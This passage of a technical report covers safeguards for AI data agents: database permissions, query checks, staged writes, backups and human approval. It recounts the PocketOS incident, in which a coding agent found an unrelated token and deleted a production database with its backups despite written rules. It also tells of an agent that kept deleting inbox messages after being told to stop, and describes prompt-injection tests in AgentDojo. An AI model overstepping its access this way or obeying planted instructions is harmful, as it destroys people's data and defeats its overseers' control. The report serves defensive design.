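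These tests are close to real data work because the task is to write SQL for someone with limited rights. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules. But if a large company's agents ran a million queries a month, a violation rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 violations. There is also little reason to have a model decide whether a query is permitted, since ordinary software can do it. Both studies used such software to work out which tables and columns each reference query needed, and a database does the same whenever it checks permissions. Fei and Yang conclude that enforcement should stay in the database. A model that knows the rules is still useful because it can explain a refusal or find a permitted alternative before the database returns an error.

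### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent used a credential to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. "Production" means the live system that customers use, as opposed to "staging", a copy for testing. A data agent with a similar credential could do the same.

Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on 25 April, the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

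The agent had no credential for that, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway never warned him it could do anything else. But the token gave access to every operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

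The volume held both the production database and its own backups. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane's team spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms the central facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine, the token had the widest scope available, and the deletion ran immediately. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the same action, but its programming interface did not. Independent support comes from Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), where an employee tells another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the programming interface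 are immediate and permanent.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Neither account says that Railway offered a token just for managing domains, but a token limited to the staging environment should have protected production.

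Crane is the only source for several details, including the nature of the task, the file where the agent found the token and the written rules against destructive actions. He also published a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but this detail appears in neither Crane's post nor Railway's.

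Reports also conflict about whether PocketOS got its data back. Crane first wrote that Railway still had no answer after 30 hours, and Techzine reported that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The data therefore came back, and Techzine's report describes the earlier situation. The evidence that the recovery was complete comes mainly from Railway.

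Crane concludes that the written rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and the case supports him. It also shows a weakness of pass-through access. Crane presumably had the right to delete his own company's database, so an agent with exactly his rights could have deleted it too. A task credential for staging would have been safer, but only if the agent could find no other credential. Limiting a data agent's token does little good if the agent can read a script that contains an administrator's password.

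Railway has since changed its interface so that deletions take effect after 48 hours. For AI tools, it also recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores none of them on the user's disk, and has the user pick which projects the tool can access.

### Setting privileges for each task

Writing a task credential by hand for every request would be tedious. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

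The rules can change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says, and the email asks for a summary on Slack. At first, the rules only let the agent search for that email. After reading it, the model proposes rules that also let the agent read recent emails and post to Slack. A program that solves logic problems then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, they take effect automatically. If they allow anything more, they need approval, so even a model fooled by hostile text cannot expand its own permissions without approval.

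Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks either way. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo widened the permissions, so a person would have few of these to approve.

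The main tests approved all of these wider permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the protection is only as good as the rules, and that Progent does not cover attacks that change only what the agent writes in its answer. Such an attack could put a false figure in the answer, which may be the worst outcome for an analyst.

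Neither benchmark focuses on database work, which poses a further problem because many database agents have a single tool that runs any SQL. A rule that allows this tool allows everything the account can do, and a rule about the text of the SQL is hard to write safely because the same deletion can be expressed in many ways.

*BridgeScope* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, Alibaba, 2026) removes that obstacle by splitting the general tool into separate ones for reading, inserting, updating and so on. The agent receives a tool only if the user has the matching right on at least one table. If a user may only read sales data, the agent gets only the reading tool and cannot delete anything. The software then checks each table in a query against the user's rights and a list of tables the user has put off limits to the agent. A manager who may read salaries can therefore stop the agent from reading them.

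BridgeScope's table descriptions include forbidden tables and mark them as forbidden. Given how GPT-5-mini behaved when columns were missing, this is probably better than omitting them when a table's name reveals nothing sensitive. Knowing the limits early also lets the agent abandon impossible tasks sooner, which Weng and colleagues report cuts its use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by up to 80%. That figure doesn't measure how many forbidden reads the system stopped.

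### How Meta's agents decide on access

All of these systems depend on someone having already decided what each analyst may read. In a large company, that decision is a bottleneck because data owners receive a stream of requests from people they don't know. In August 2025, Meta described a system in which a user agent acts for the employee who wants data and an owner agent acts for the team that controls it.

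When an employee can't open a table, the user agent has three options. It can suggest an alternative, such as a less restricted table or a version of the query without the restricted columns. It can write a formal request for access. A person still oversees this process, although Meta expects these agents to work more independently over time. Or it can seek a "partial data preview", which gives the employee a small amount of data to explore.

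For a preview, the user agent first tries to infer why the employee needs the data. It reads their profile and their recent code changes, tasks, posts, incident reports, dashboards and documents. If a broken data pipeline woke an engineer at midnight, for example, the engineer's next queries probably concern the repair. The system also analyses the structure of the query, such as whether it returns totals or a random sample.

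The owner agent then identifies the tables and columns involved and looks up their descriptions and the owner's written procedures. A language model makes a decision and gives its reasons. Next, a fixed set of rules calculates the risk, and the software makes sure the decision fits that risk. This protects against a malfunctioning or manipulated model.

Each employee also has a daily budget based on how much data they usually access. Meta calls this budget its first line of defence. The system stores every decision along with the query and the agents' reasoning, and data owners can review the decisions and send feedback.

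The inferred business need looks like the weakest part of this design. Employees write many of the posts and tasks that the agent reads, so someone who wanted a table could write posts or tasks that suggest they need it. The budget and the risk rules are valuable because they don't depend on that inference. But the budget limits the amount of data, not its sensitivity, and people who routinely read a lot have larger budgets. Meta measures the system's accuracy and recall every day on past requests, but its post gives no accuracy figures. The post is therefore good evidence of how such a system can work, but it doesn't show how often the system is right.

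### When permitted queries reveal a secret

An agent can follow every access rule and still disclose something that the rules protect. Suppose the retailer lets managers see average salaries but not individual ones. A manager asks for the average salary of a team of five, and the answer is 52,000. They then ask for the average without the newest member, and the answer is 50,000. Now the manager can work out the newest member's salary:

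5 × 52,000 − 4 × 50,000 = 260,000 − 200,000 = 60,000.

Both queries return only averages, so a check that looks at one query at a time will allow them. Fei and Yang give a related example, in which a role can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. An agent that multiplies 30 an hour by 2,000 hours gets the same 60,000. Their benchmark doesn't count this as a violation, and neither would ordinary database permissions.

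Data agents make this more likely. Working out the first salary by hand takes some thought, but an agent that has learned to work around restricted columns may rebuild one without being asked. Meta's agents rewrite queries to avoid restricted columns, and OpenAI's in-house agent switches to datasets that the analyst can open. Both behaviors are helpful, but they could also lead an agent to rebuild restricted data.

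**Minimum group size.** The simplest defence is to refuse any average that covers fewer than, say, five people. This blocks the second query in the example, but not the same trick on a larger department. If 50 people earn 52,000 on average and 49 of them average 51,836.73, the missing person earns 60,000. The rule also removes small shops and small teams from honest users' reports.

**Query budgets.** The system can limit how many queries a person runs on sensitive data, or refuse a query whose group nearly matches an earlier query's. A count is a poor limit because two queries were enough here, while a careful agent may run a dozen for one legitimate request. Checking for overlap works better, but the system has to store every query and compare new ones against them. The check also blocks ordinary follow-up questions, such as the average without part-time staff. Two colleagues can still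 each run one of the queries and combine the results, unless the system tracks them together.

**Added noise.** The system can add a small random error to each answer. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1,000, so that most averages are off by less than 2%. The manager's calculation multiplies one error by five and the other by four, so the standard deviation of the result is

√((5 × 1,000)² + (4 × 1,000)²) ≈ 6,400.

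The manager learns only that the newest member earns 60,000, give or take 6,400. But if the system draws a new error for each answer, the manager can cut the uncertainty to 640 by asking both questions 100 times and averaging the answers. The system can reuse the same error when a query is repeated exactly, but an agent can ask for the same average in many different ways.

Differential privacy is a mathematical method for handling repeated queries. It requires that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the data owner chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The epsilons of successive queries add up, so ten queries at 0.1 use a total of 1. The system stops answering when the total reaches a limit.

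The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could change the answer. If salaries range from 0 to 100,000, one person in a team of five can change the average by up to 100,000 / 5 = 20,000. With the most common form of noise, the typical error is that maximum change divided by ε. At ε = 1, the error is 20,000 for the team, which makes its average useless, but 20 for a group of 5,000 employees.

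Noise therefore protects statistics about large groups better than those about small teams, where the manager's trick is easiest. Two reports of the same figure may also disagree, which a finance team could hardly accept for net revenue. For payroll, the data owner could give the agent a table of averages for fixed groups but no access to individual records. The manager could then no longer choose a group that leaves out one person. Even so, if one member leaves between two quarters and nothing else about the team changes, the two averages and the team's size reveal what that person earned.

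## Automatic checks on queries, results and changes to data

A query that the analyst is allowed to run can still return the wrong number or slow the database for other users. Ordinary software can check for both problems without involving a person, by examining the query before it runs and testing the result afterwards.

### Before the query runs

The software first parses the query, turning its text into a tree of tables, joins, filters and calculations. If the query is missing a closing bracket, the parser cannot build a valid tree and rejects the query.

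The tree shows what type of statement the agent has written. If the agent only needs to answer questions, the software can allow SELECT, which reads data, and reject UPDATE, DELETE and DROP, which change or remove it. Checking only the first word would miss some changes, because in PostgreSQL a statement that starts with WITH can delete rows, and a SELECT can call a stored function that writes data. The agent's database account should therefore also lack write permission. Agno's *Safe data access*, a guide for people who build data agents, sets the connection to read-only but notes that this is only a default setting and that the account's permissions determine what the agent can actually change.

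Next, the software checks that every table and column in the query exists in the database's catalogue, which catches names the model has invented. *ErrorLLM* (2026) adds fixed rules that check the structure of the parsed query for obvious mismatches, and uses a language model to look for subtler errors of meaning.

A dry run then estimates how much work the query would take. In PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN in front of a query returns the database's plan and its estimate of the number of rows, without running the query. If the agent forgot the condition that links two tables of a million rows each, the estimate would be about a trillion rows, and the software could stop the query before it runs. Microsoft points out that a production database is usually a shared system, so one demanding query can affect everybody. EXPLAIN ANALYZE, however, runs the statement in order to time it, so an agent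 that uses it to check a deletion will delete the rows.

Time and row limits are a backup for when the estimate is wrong. A time limit of, say, 30 seconds stops a runaway query. A row limit keeps the agent from loading millions of rows, but it can cause a silent error. If the tool returns only the first 1,000 of 5,000 orders and the agent adds them up, the total will be too low, so the tool must report that it cut the list short.

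Passing all these checks is weak evidence that a query is correct. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classified 667 wrong queries that an older model, CodeS, had written for questions in the BIRD benchmark. Of these, 658 were valid SQL that did not match the question. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 800 BIRD questions and found that whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance.

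### Testing the result

After the run, the software can test the rows that came back. Each test also has a way of raising a false alarm.

| Test | What it can catch at the retailer | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Empty result | A filter for "Business" when the table stores "business" | There may really have been no refunds last week |
| Repeated keys | The same order twice in a list of orders | A list of items sold should repeat the order number |
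| Missing values | A blank where private customers' revenue should be | Optional fields are often blank |
| Implausible range | Revenue 73% above the previous quarter | A sale may have caused a real jump |
| Known total | Segments that add up to more than the ledger shows | The ledger may count a late order in another quarter |

According to Xu and colleagues, common mistakes that can silently invalidate a result include joins that multiply rows, misplaced filters and unhandled missing values. When an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when it has zero rows, OpenAI's in-house agent investigates and then tries again.

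A test for missing values has to check the individual orders before SUM adds them up, or it can overlook an error in the total. Suppose the agent computes net revenue but leaves out COALESCE, the function that counts a missing refund as zero. Order 2 has no refund, so the database subtracts a missing value from 60 and gets a missing value. SUM skips missing values, so the total is 80 instead of 140, with no blank in the result. If the analyst asked for a split by segment, the private customers' row would be blank and the test would catch it.

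Range tests need a threshold, and no single threshold suits every case. A 50% limit on quarterly growth would flag revenue that jumped from 150 to 260, but not an error that adds 5%. A 4% limit would flag both, along with many ordinary quarters.

Comparing with a known total is the strongest of these tests for sums, but it doesn't show whether the agent divided the total correctly. Either date for the retailer's customer segments would pass, because 80 plus 60 and 140 plus zero both equal 140.

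Filters are even harder to check. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classifies 288 errors of meaning in SQL from four models. Wrong filters account for 129, compared with 44 wrong joins, 31 wrong calculations such as sums or counts, and 30 wrong groupings. A wrong filter often returns a plausible number of plausible rows, with no repeated keys and no blanks. A known total would help only if somebody had already calculated it for exactly the same selection of orders.

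### The order that counts twice

Suppose the analyst asks for gross revenue, which ignores refunds, from last quarter's shipped orders. The agent needs to know which orders have shipped, so it joins the shipments table:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS gross_revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.order_date >= DATE '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date <  DATE '2026-10-01';
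```

The join returns one row for each match, and order 1 has two shipments:

| Order | Shipment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 |
| 1 | B | 100 |
| 2 | C | 60 |

The query returns 260, although the two orders brought in only 160. Most of the checks let it through:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Syntax and statement type | Pass: valid SQL that only reads |
| Table and column names | Pass: all of them exist |
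| Permissions | Pass: the analyst may read both tables |
| Dry run and limits | Pass: five rows to read and one to return |
| Empty result and missing values | Pass |
| Repeated keys in the result | Pass: the result is a single number |
| Row count per order, before the sum | **Fail:** three rows for two orders |
| Reconciliation with the ledger | **Fail:** the ledger shows 160 for all orders |

The row-count test runs the same join but counts the rows and the different order numbers, and gets 3 and 2. The ledger comparison works because shipped orders can't have brought in more than all orders together. The row count is more useful for finding the fault because it points to the join. Reconciliation shows only that a total is wrong, as *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) points out, and in a long chain of calculations that may be months after the mistake.

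An agent that learns of the duplicate may fix it incorrectly. Changing the sum to SUM(DISTINCT o.amount) gives 160 here, but it removes repeated amounts rather than repeated orders. If a third order were also worth 60, the sum would omit it. A correct query keeps one row per order and only checks whether a matching shipment exists.

Karayannidis proposes catching the error before the query runs by tracking each table's grain, meaning what one row represents. The orders table has one row per order and the shipments table has one row per shipment, so the joined table has one row per shipment. Adding up an amount that belongs to an order is then suspect, and software can work this out from the tables' keys without reading any data. This check would also raise fewer false alarms than a test that flags every repeated order number, since that test would flag even a correct sum of the prices of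 individual items in an order.

The evidence for this method is mainly machine-checked proofs and a test of the join rule against PostgreSQL, so the share of errors it would catch in agents' queries is still unknown. The method also depends on someone declaring the right keys. Many data warehouses store declared keys without enforcing them, so if a fault loads the same order into the orders table twice, the calculation will not detect the duplicate.

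Testing on a small sample could easily miss the double count. If every order in the retailer's test database has exactly one shipment, the faulty query gives the right total, so the database should contain at least one order with two shipments. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes the same problem in data pipelines and adds that agents now write pipeline code faster than anyone can review it.

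### Review by a second model

A second language model can judge whether a query matches the question, which none of the fixed tests can do. Richardson compared this kind of review with signals that need less computation, using the 800 BIRD questions, of which GPT-4o-mini had answered 45% correctly. Richardson scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

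| Signal | Correct query ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50% |
| The model writes the same query when asked repeatedly | 68% |
| Review by GPT-4o-mini | 72% |
| Review by GPT-4o | 77% |
| Review by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 82% |

The combination did best because the two reviewers made different mistakes. Even so, when Richardson used all the signals to choose which answers to release, the system could answer only 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. Without filtering, 55% of the queries were wrong, but an error rate of 24% is still too high for a finance team. A stronger model would write fewer wrong queries, though its mistakes may be harder to find. When the better GPT-4.1-mini wrote the SQL, GPT-4o-mini's score as a reviewer fell from 72% to 68%.

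Asking the model to check its own work helped much less. One round of self-correction raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 45.1% to 46.8%, and the model's stated confidence was at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries.

Giving the reviewer table descriptions along with the question and query hardly changed its score, but adding BIRD's notes on what terms mean raised it from 69% to 72%. The retailer should therefore give a reviewer its definition of net revenue. Reviewers also did poorly on grouped queries, such as "revenue by segment". On the 69 questions that needed grouping, GPT-4o's review scored 61%, below the 65% for checking whether the model repeated itself.

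Liu and colleagues tested how well six models from 2024 and early 2025 could tell wrong queries from correct ones. The test set had 2,018 pairs of questions and queries, about half of them wrong, and two doctoral students had removed faulty reference queries beforehand. The models caught between 67% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 87% (Qwen2.5-72B) of the wrong queries. Gemini wrongly flagged 14% of the correct queries, and Qwen flagged 38%.

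False alarms matter more when most queries are correct. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries and flagged 31.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if an agent wrote 1,000 queries and 100 were wrong, GPT-4o would catch 85 of the wrong queries but also flag about 284 correct ones. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, and analysts would soon learn to ignore them.

When Liu and colleagues also asked what was wrong, the models identified missing or unnecessary removal of duplicates in at most 7% of the cases where that was the error. Newer models may well do better, but they can't determine from text alone how many shipments an order has.

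A reviewer that can query the database is better placed to find this out. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used OpenAI's o3 to build one that looks for faults in human-written queries. It checks one aspect of a query at a time, for up to 30 rounds, and writes a report. Experts confirmed 83% of its warnings on BIRD Mini-Dev. It also found 86% of the 161 faulty examples that another team's experts had already listed, though it may catch a smaller share of unlisted errors. This task resembles checking an agent's work, since the reviewer has a question, a query and a database in both cases.

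### Comparing independently written queries

Another check has several models answer the same question without seeing each other's work. If their results differ from the agent's, the software holds the answer back. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SALUS* that if four models are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four agree on a wrong answer is at most 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%.

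Zhou and colleagues used the method to look for faulty reference queries in BIRD. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a query for 200 randomly chosen questions, and a majority vote flagged each reference whose result differed from most of the models' results. The vote caught 60 of the 68 references that people had judged faulty and wrongly flagged 25 of the other 132. A more elaborate version, which learns how reliable each model is on each kind of query, caught 62 and wrongly flagged 15.

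These numbers are encouraging, but they come from models checking queries written by people. If another model had written the query, the checkers would be more likely to share its mistakes. The 1.5% calculation assumes that errors are independent, and there is good evidence that they often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, finds that switching on a model's reasoning mode makes two of its wrong answers more likely to match. In a small test on science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also finds that models from different companies share some confident errors.

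None of these three studies used SQL. Two models are less likely to produce the same wrong revenue figure by accident than to pick the same wrong option from a short list. Shared misreadings are the greater danger for data agents, because models that misread a question the same way will usually compute the same wrong number.

Suppose the analyst wants each customer's segment at the time of the order, but the customers table holds only the current segment. All four models will probably use that column and return the same wrong results. A reviewer model that reads the same table description will approve the query because the column name matches the request. Agreement among the five models is then hardly better evidence that the query is correct than one model's answer.

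BIRD's database of California schools includes a misleading column description. The column "rtype" is described as not useful, but Jin and Zhu found that it separates schools from school districts. At least five reference queries about schools leave it out. Models that rely on the description would tend to leave it out too, and then neither a vote nor a comparison with the reference would reveal the mistake.

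The remedy is evidence that does not depend on the same description, such as the ledger or a data owner who knows what the column means. *SQLens* (2025) similarly argues for combining a language model's judgement about the logic of the query with signals from the database, which are good at finding structural errors and wrong values.

### Faulty reference answers

Most published measurements of these checks count a query as correct if its result matches the result of a reference query that a person wrote. Many of the reference queries in the best-known benchmarks are wrong.

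Jin and Zhu found faults in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 examples with published reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%), which is based on company databases. The Spider figure is for the reference queries as of August 2025, which the benchmark's team updated that October. In both sets, the most common cause was a poor understanding of the data. Four of the Spider queries contain the same mistake as the retailer's, a join or similar operation that multiplies rows.

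Other audits of BIRD give lower figures. Zhou and colleagues judged 34% of their 200 examples faulty, while *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports correcting 412 examples, or 27% of the development set. Jin and Zhu's figure is higher partly because they also count questions that are ambiguous or don't specify the output clearly. Even the lower rates are far too high for comparing systems that differ by a few points. BIRD's team released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found.

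Jin and Zhu also drew 100 BIRD examples at random, corrected the 48 that had faults, and retested 16 systems on the whole sample. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Because Richardson treated BIRD's references as correct, a reviewer that rightly rejected a query could lose points if the reference contained the same mistake. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes similar cases in pipeline tests, in which an agent's SQL was correct but failed because the reference data contained duplicate rows.

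The best models now do very well on corrected questions. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on expert-checked examples. The model scored 93.8% on a fully corrected BIRD Mini-Dev and 91.4% on a version that kept the original, often unclear questions. They compare it with a human score of 92.96%, but that score comes from BIRD's separate test set, so "human-level" is a loose description. Of the 64 failures they examined, 69% came from ambiguous questions, where the model's query reflected a defensible reading that differed from the reference.

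This is strong evidence that writing SQL is nearly solved for clear questions on small databases of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would query a company's data warehouse, because the model had trained on BIRD-style questions and accuracy falls as the number of tables grows.

Matching the results of a correct reference query doesn't prove that a query is correct either, because a wrong query can return the right rows on one particular database. Zhu and Choi found an average false positive rate of 32.8% when they used matching results to judge queries in training. Jin and Zhu found an example in a question about the slowest lap in a motor race. The faulty query sorted lap times as text, which would put "11:00" before "2:00", but no lap in the data was long enough for this to affect the result. When they added an eleven-minute lap, the query's result no longer matched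 the reference.

A company that writes its own reference queries can also add rows that make likely wrong queries return different results from correct ones. It should have a second person check the reference queries. Like OpenAI's tests, these queries only help with known questions, because new questions arrive without a reference query, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out.

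### An UPDATE that reaches 40,000 rows

Unlike a wrong SELECT, a wrong UPDATE overwrites data. The main protection is a staged write, in which the software makes the change in an open transaction or on a copy, and applies it to the real data only after checks.

Suppose the retailer now has 40,000 orders. An analyst uploads a table called refund_list with 40 refunded orders and asks the agent to mark them as closed. The agent writes:

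```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM refund_list);
```

This looks right, but in refund_list the column is called "order_no". When the database can't find "order_id" there, it uses the orders table's "order_id" instead. The condition then compares each order number with itself, so it is true for all 40,000 orders. SQL allows this, so the database reports no error. A simple name check could miss it too, because a column called "order_id" does exist.

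A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. With a transaction and a limit on affected rows, the update goes like this:

1. Software outside the model counts the rows in refund_list and records 40 as the expected number.
2. It opens a transaction and runs the UPDATE. The database reports 40,000 changed rows, while other users still see the old data.
3. The software compares 40,000 with 40 and sends ROLLBACK, which discards the changes. If the numbers had matched, it would have gone on to the remaining tests and then sent COMMIT, which makes the changes permanent.

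The expected number of rows must come from somewhere other than the agent's own condition. If the agent first counts the orders that meet its condition, it gets 40,000, the update changes 40,000, and the check passes even if the condition is wrong. When nobody knows the right number, a fixed ceiling, such as 500 rows, is a reasonable fallback, although it will also block legitimate bulk changes.

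An update that closed the wrong 40 orders would still pass the limit on the number of changes, so the software should also check that every newly closed order is on the analyst's list.

Transactions also have limits. If the agent's script emails customers, a rollback does not recall the emails. In MySQL, dropping a table takes effect at once, even inside a transaction. An open transaction also locks the rows it has changed, so other updates to those rows have to wait. That is fine for a few seconds of automatic tests, but not for the time it takes a colleague to become available and review the change.

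### Branches that the software verifies before merging

For slower reviews, the agent can work on a copy of the data. Copying a large database takes a lot of time and storage, so some newer systems use branches, an idea from software development. *GitLake* (2026) explains how this works in a lakehouse, which stores data in files but adds features of a database. Each saved state of the data is a commit. A new branch is a pointer to the same commit as the main version, so creating one doesn't copy any data. When the agent writes to the branch, the branch points to a new commit and the main version doesn't change. A merge brings the branch's changes into the main version, unless they conflict with changes someone else made in the meantime.

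*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a prototype in which an agent repairs a failed pipeline of taxi data on Bauplan, a lakehouse platform. The agent can try anything on its branch. A fixed program then checks the branch and allows the merge only if the branch passes. In the version described in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), an engineer writes that program, the platform runs it, and an engineer then supervises the review and merge. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) adds data contracts, which use type checks to catch mismatches between tables.

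Branches are very good at keeping unfinished work away from the real data, but whether the merged data is correct depends on the verifying program. If the program only checks that the orders table still has 40,000 rows and that every status is a permitted word, it will approve a branch on which the agent has closed every order. A data contract would approve it too, since "closed" is a valid status. The program has to test whether the agent made the change the analyst asked for, for example that exactly the 40 listed orders have changed. Someone other than the agent should write the program, because the agent would probably build any misreading of the request into the test. *GitLake* itself cautions that reviewed merges are not enough to ensure correctness. These papers describe designs and early prototypes, so they are better evidence that branching is practical than of how many bad changes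 it stops.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Some bad changes will pass every test, so the retailer also needs a way to undo them. With delayed deletion, the database marks a table or row as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. This uses extra storage and can conflict with a legal duty to erase a customer's data promptly.

Delayed deletion doesn't help with an UPDATE that overwrites values. To recover those values, the company needs backups stored in a separate place, under a credential that the agent can't access. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its database, and one command deleted both.

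Restoring a backup can also lose newer data. Suppose the faulty update closes all 40,000 orders at 10 a.m. and somebody notices at 4 p.m. Restoring the 9 a.m. backup over the live database would repair the statuses but lose seven hours of new orders. The data team would do better to restore the backup beside the live database and copy back only the old status values, skipping any order whose status has properly changed since.

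The company also has to keep backups for longer than its errors usually stay hidden. An outage is obvious within minutes, but an error in the refunds table may go unnoticed until the quarterly accounts. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, by then they will all contain the error.

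## Human approval before the agent acts

Automatic tests can only compare a change with information the software already has, such as the expected number of rows. For other changes, many systems use an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. How well this works depends on which actions need approval, who gives it, what the prompt shows, and how many prompts that person has already answered.

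### Pausing and resuming a run

Suppose an analyst at the retailer uploads a list of 40 refunded orders and asks the agent to close them. With an approval prompt, the change goes through these steps:

1. The data team sets a rule that every call to the tool for changing data needs approval.
2. The agent writes a call to that tool. The surrounding software matches the call to the rule and pauses the run before anything executes.
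3. The software saves the pending call. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal AI agents, the saved record holds the tool's name, its inputs and the reason for the call.
4. A person sees the proposed action and allows it, edits it (for example, by adding a missing filter) or refuses it.
5. The run resumes. If the person allowed the call, the software executes it and gives the agent the result. If they refused, the agent receives the refusal and can stop or propose something else.

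The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because instructing the model to wait doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

An approval request can go out of date while the run waits. Suppose the agent proposes the change at 10 a.m., a colleague adds 15 orders to the list at noon, and the analyst approves at 4 p.m. The UPDATE statement hasn't changed, but it now closes 55 orders instead of 40. The software should count the rows again just before it makes the change, and ask for approval again if the number is different.

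A refusal can also be too narrow. If the analyst refuses to let the agent delete some orders, the agent may propose marking them as deleted, which would also hide them from every report. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If nobody answers, the change should stay on hold. OpenAI's in-house agent uses a default when nobody answers its question about dates, which is reasonable for a query but would be reckless for a deletion.

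### Which actions need approval

Database tools often sort actions by the type of SQL statement. JetBrains' *AI Tools* (2026), a help page for the company's database program DataGrip, lists four permissions that a user can switch on for an AI agent:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read data | SELECT queries, with the results going to the agent |
| Change data | INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and stored routines that change data |
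| Read the structure | Looking up the structure of the databases |
| Change the structure | CREATE, ALTER and DROP, which add, alter or remove tables and other objects |

Switching on a permission lets the agent use it in every database without confirmation. The two read permissions are much safer to switch on than the two that allow changes, though a read can still expose data the analyst has no right to see. The database's own permissions should prevent that, rather than human approval, because a person who approves hundreds of harmless SELECT queries is unlikely to notice the one that reads the payroll table.

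The type of statement is only a rough guide to its potential harm. An UPDATE is harmless in the agent's own test area but could affect the whole company if run on the live orders table. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific data workflows whose approval rules also depend on where the agent writes. By default, the agent can read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change to its own settings there could widen its permissions. It must also ask before submitting any workflow.

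*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is clearest that an agent should ask before doing anything irreversible. It also gives other reasons to interrupt an agent, including high cost, effects on other people, and an action the agent has not taken before in that setting.

Rules based on these factors can handle most actions without asking a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. This approach needs fairly specific tools. Agno warns that requiring confirmation for a general SQL tool pauses every query, including reads, and recommends a narrow tool for database writes instead.

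### The analyst or the data owner

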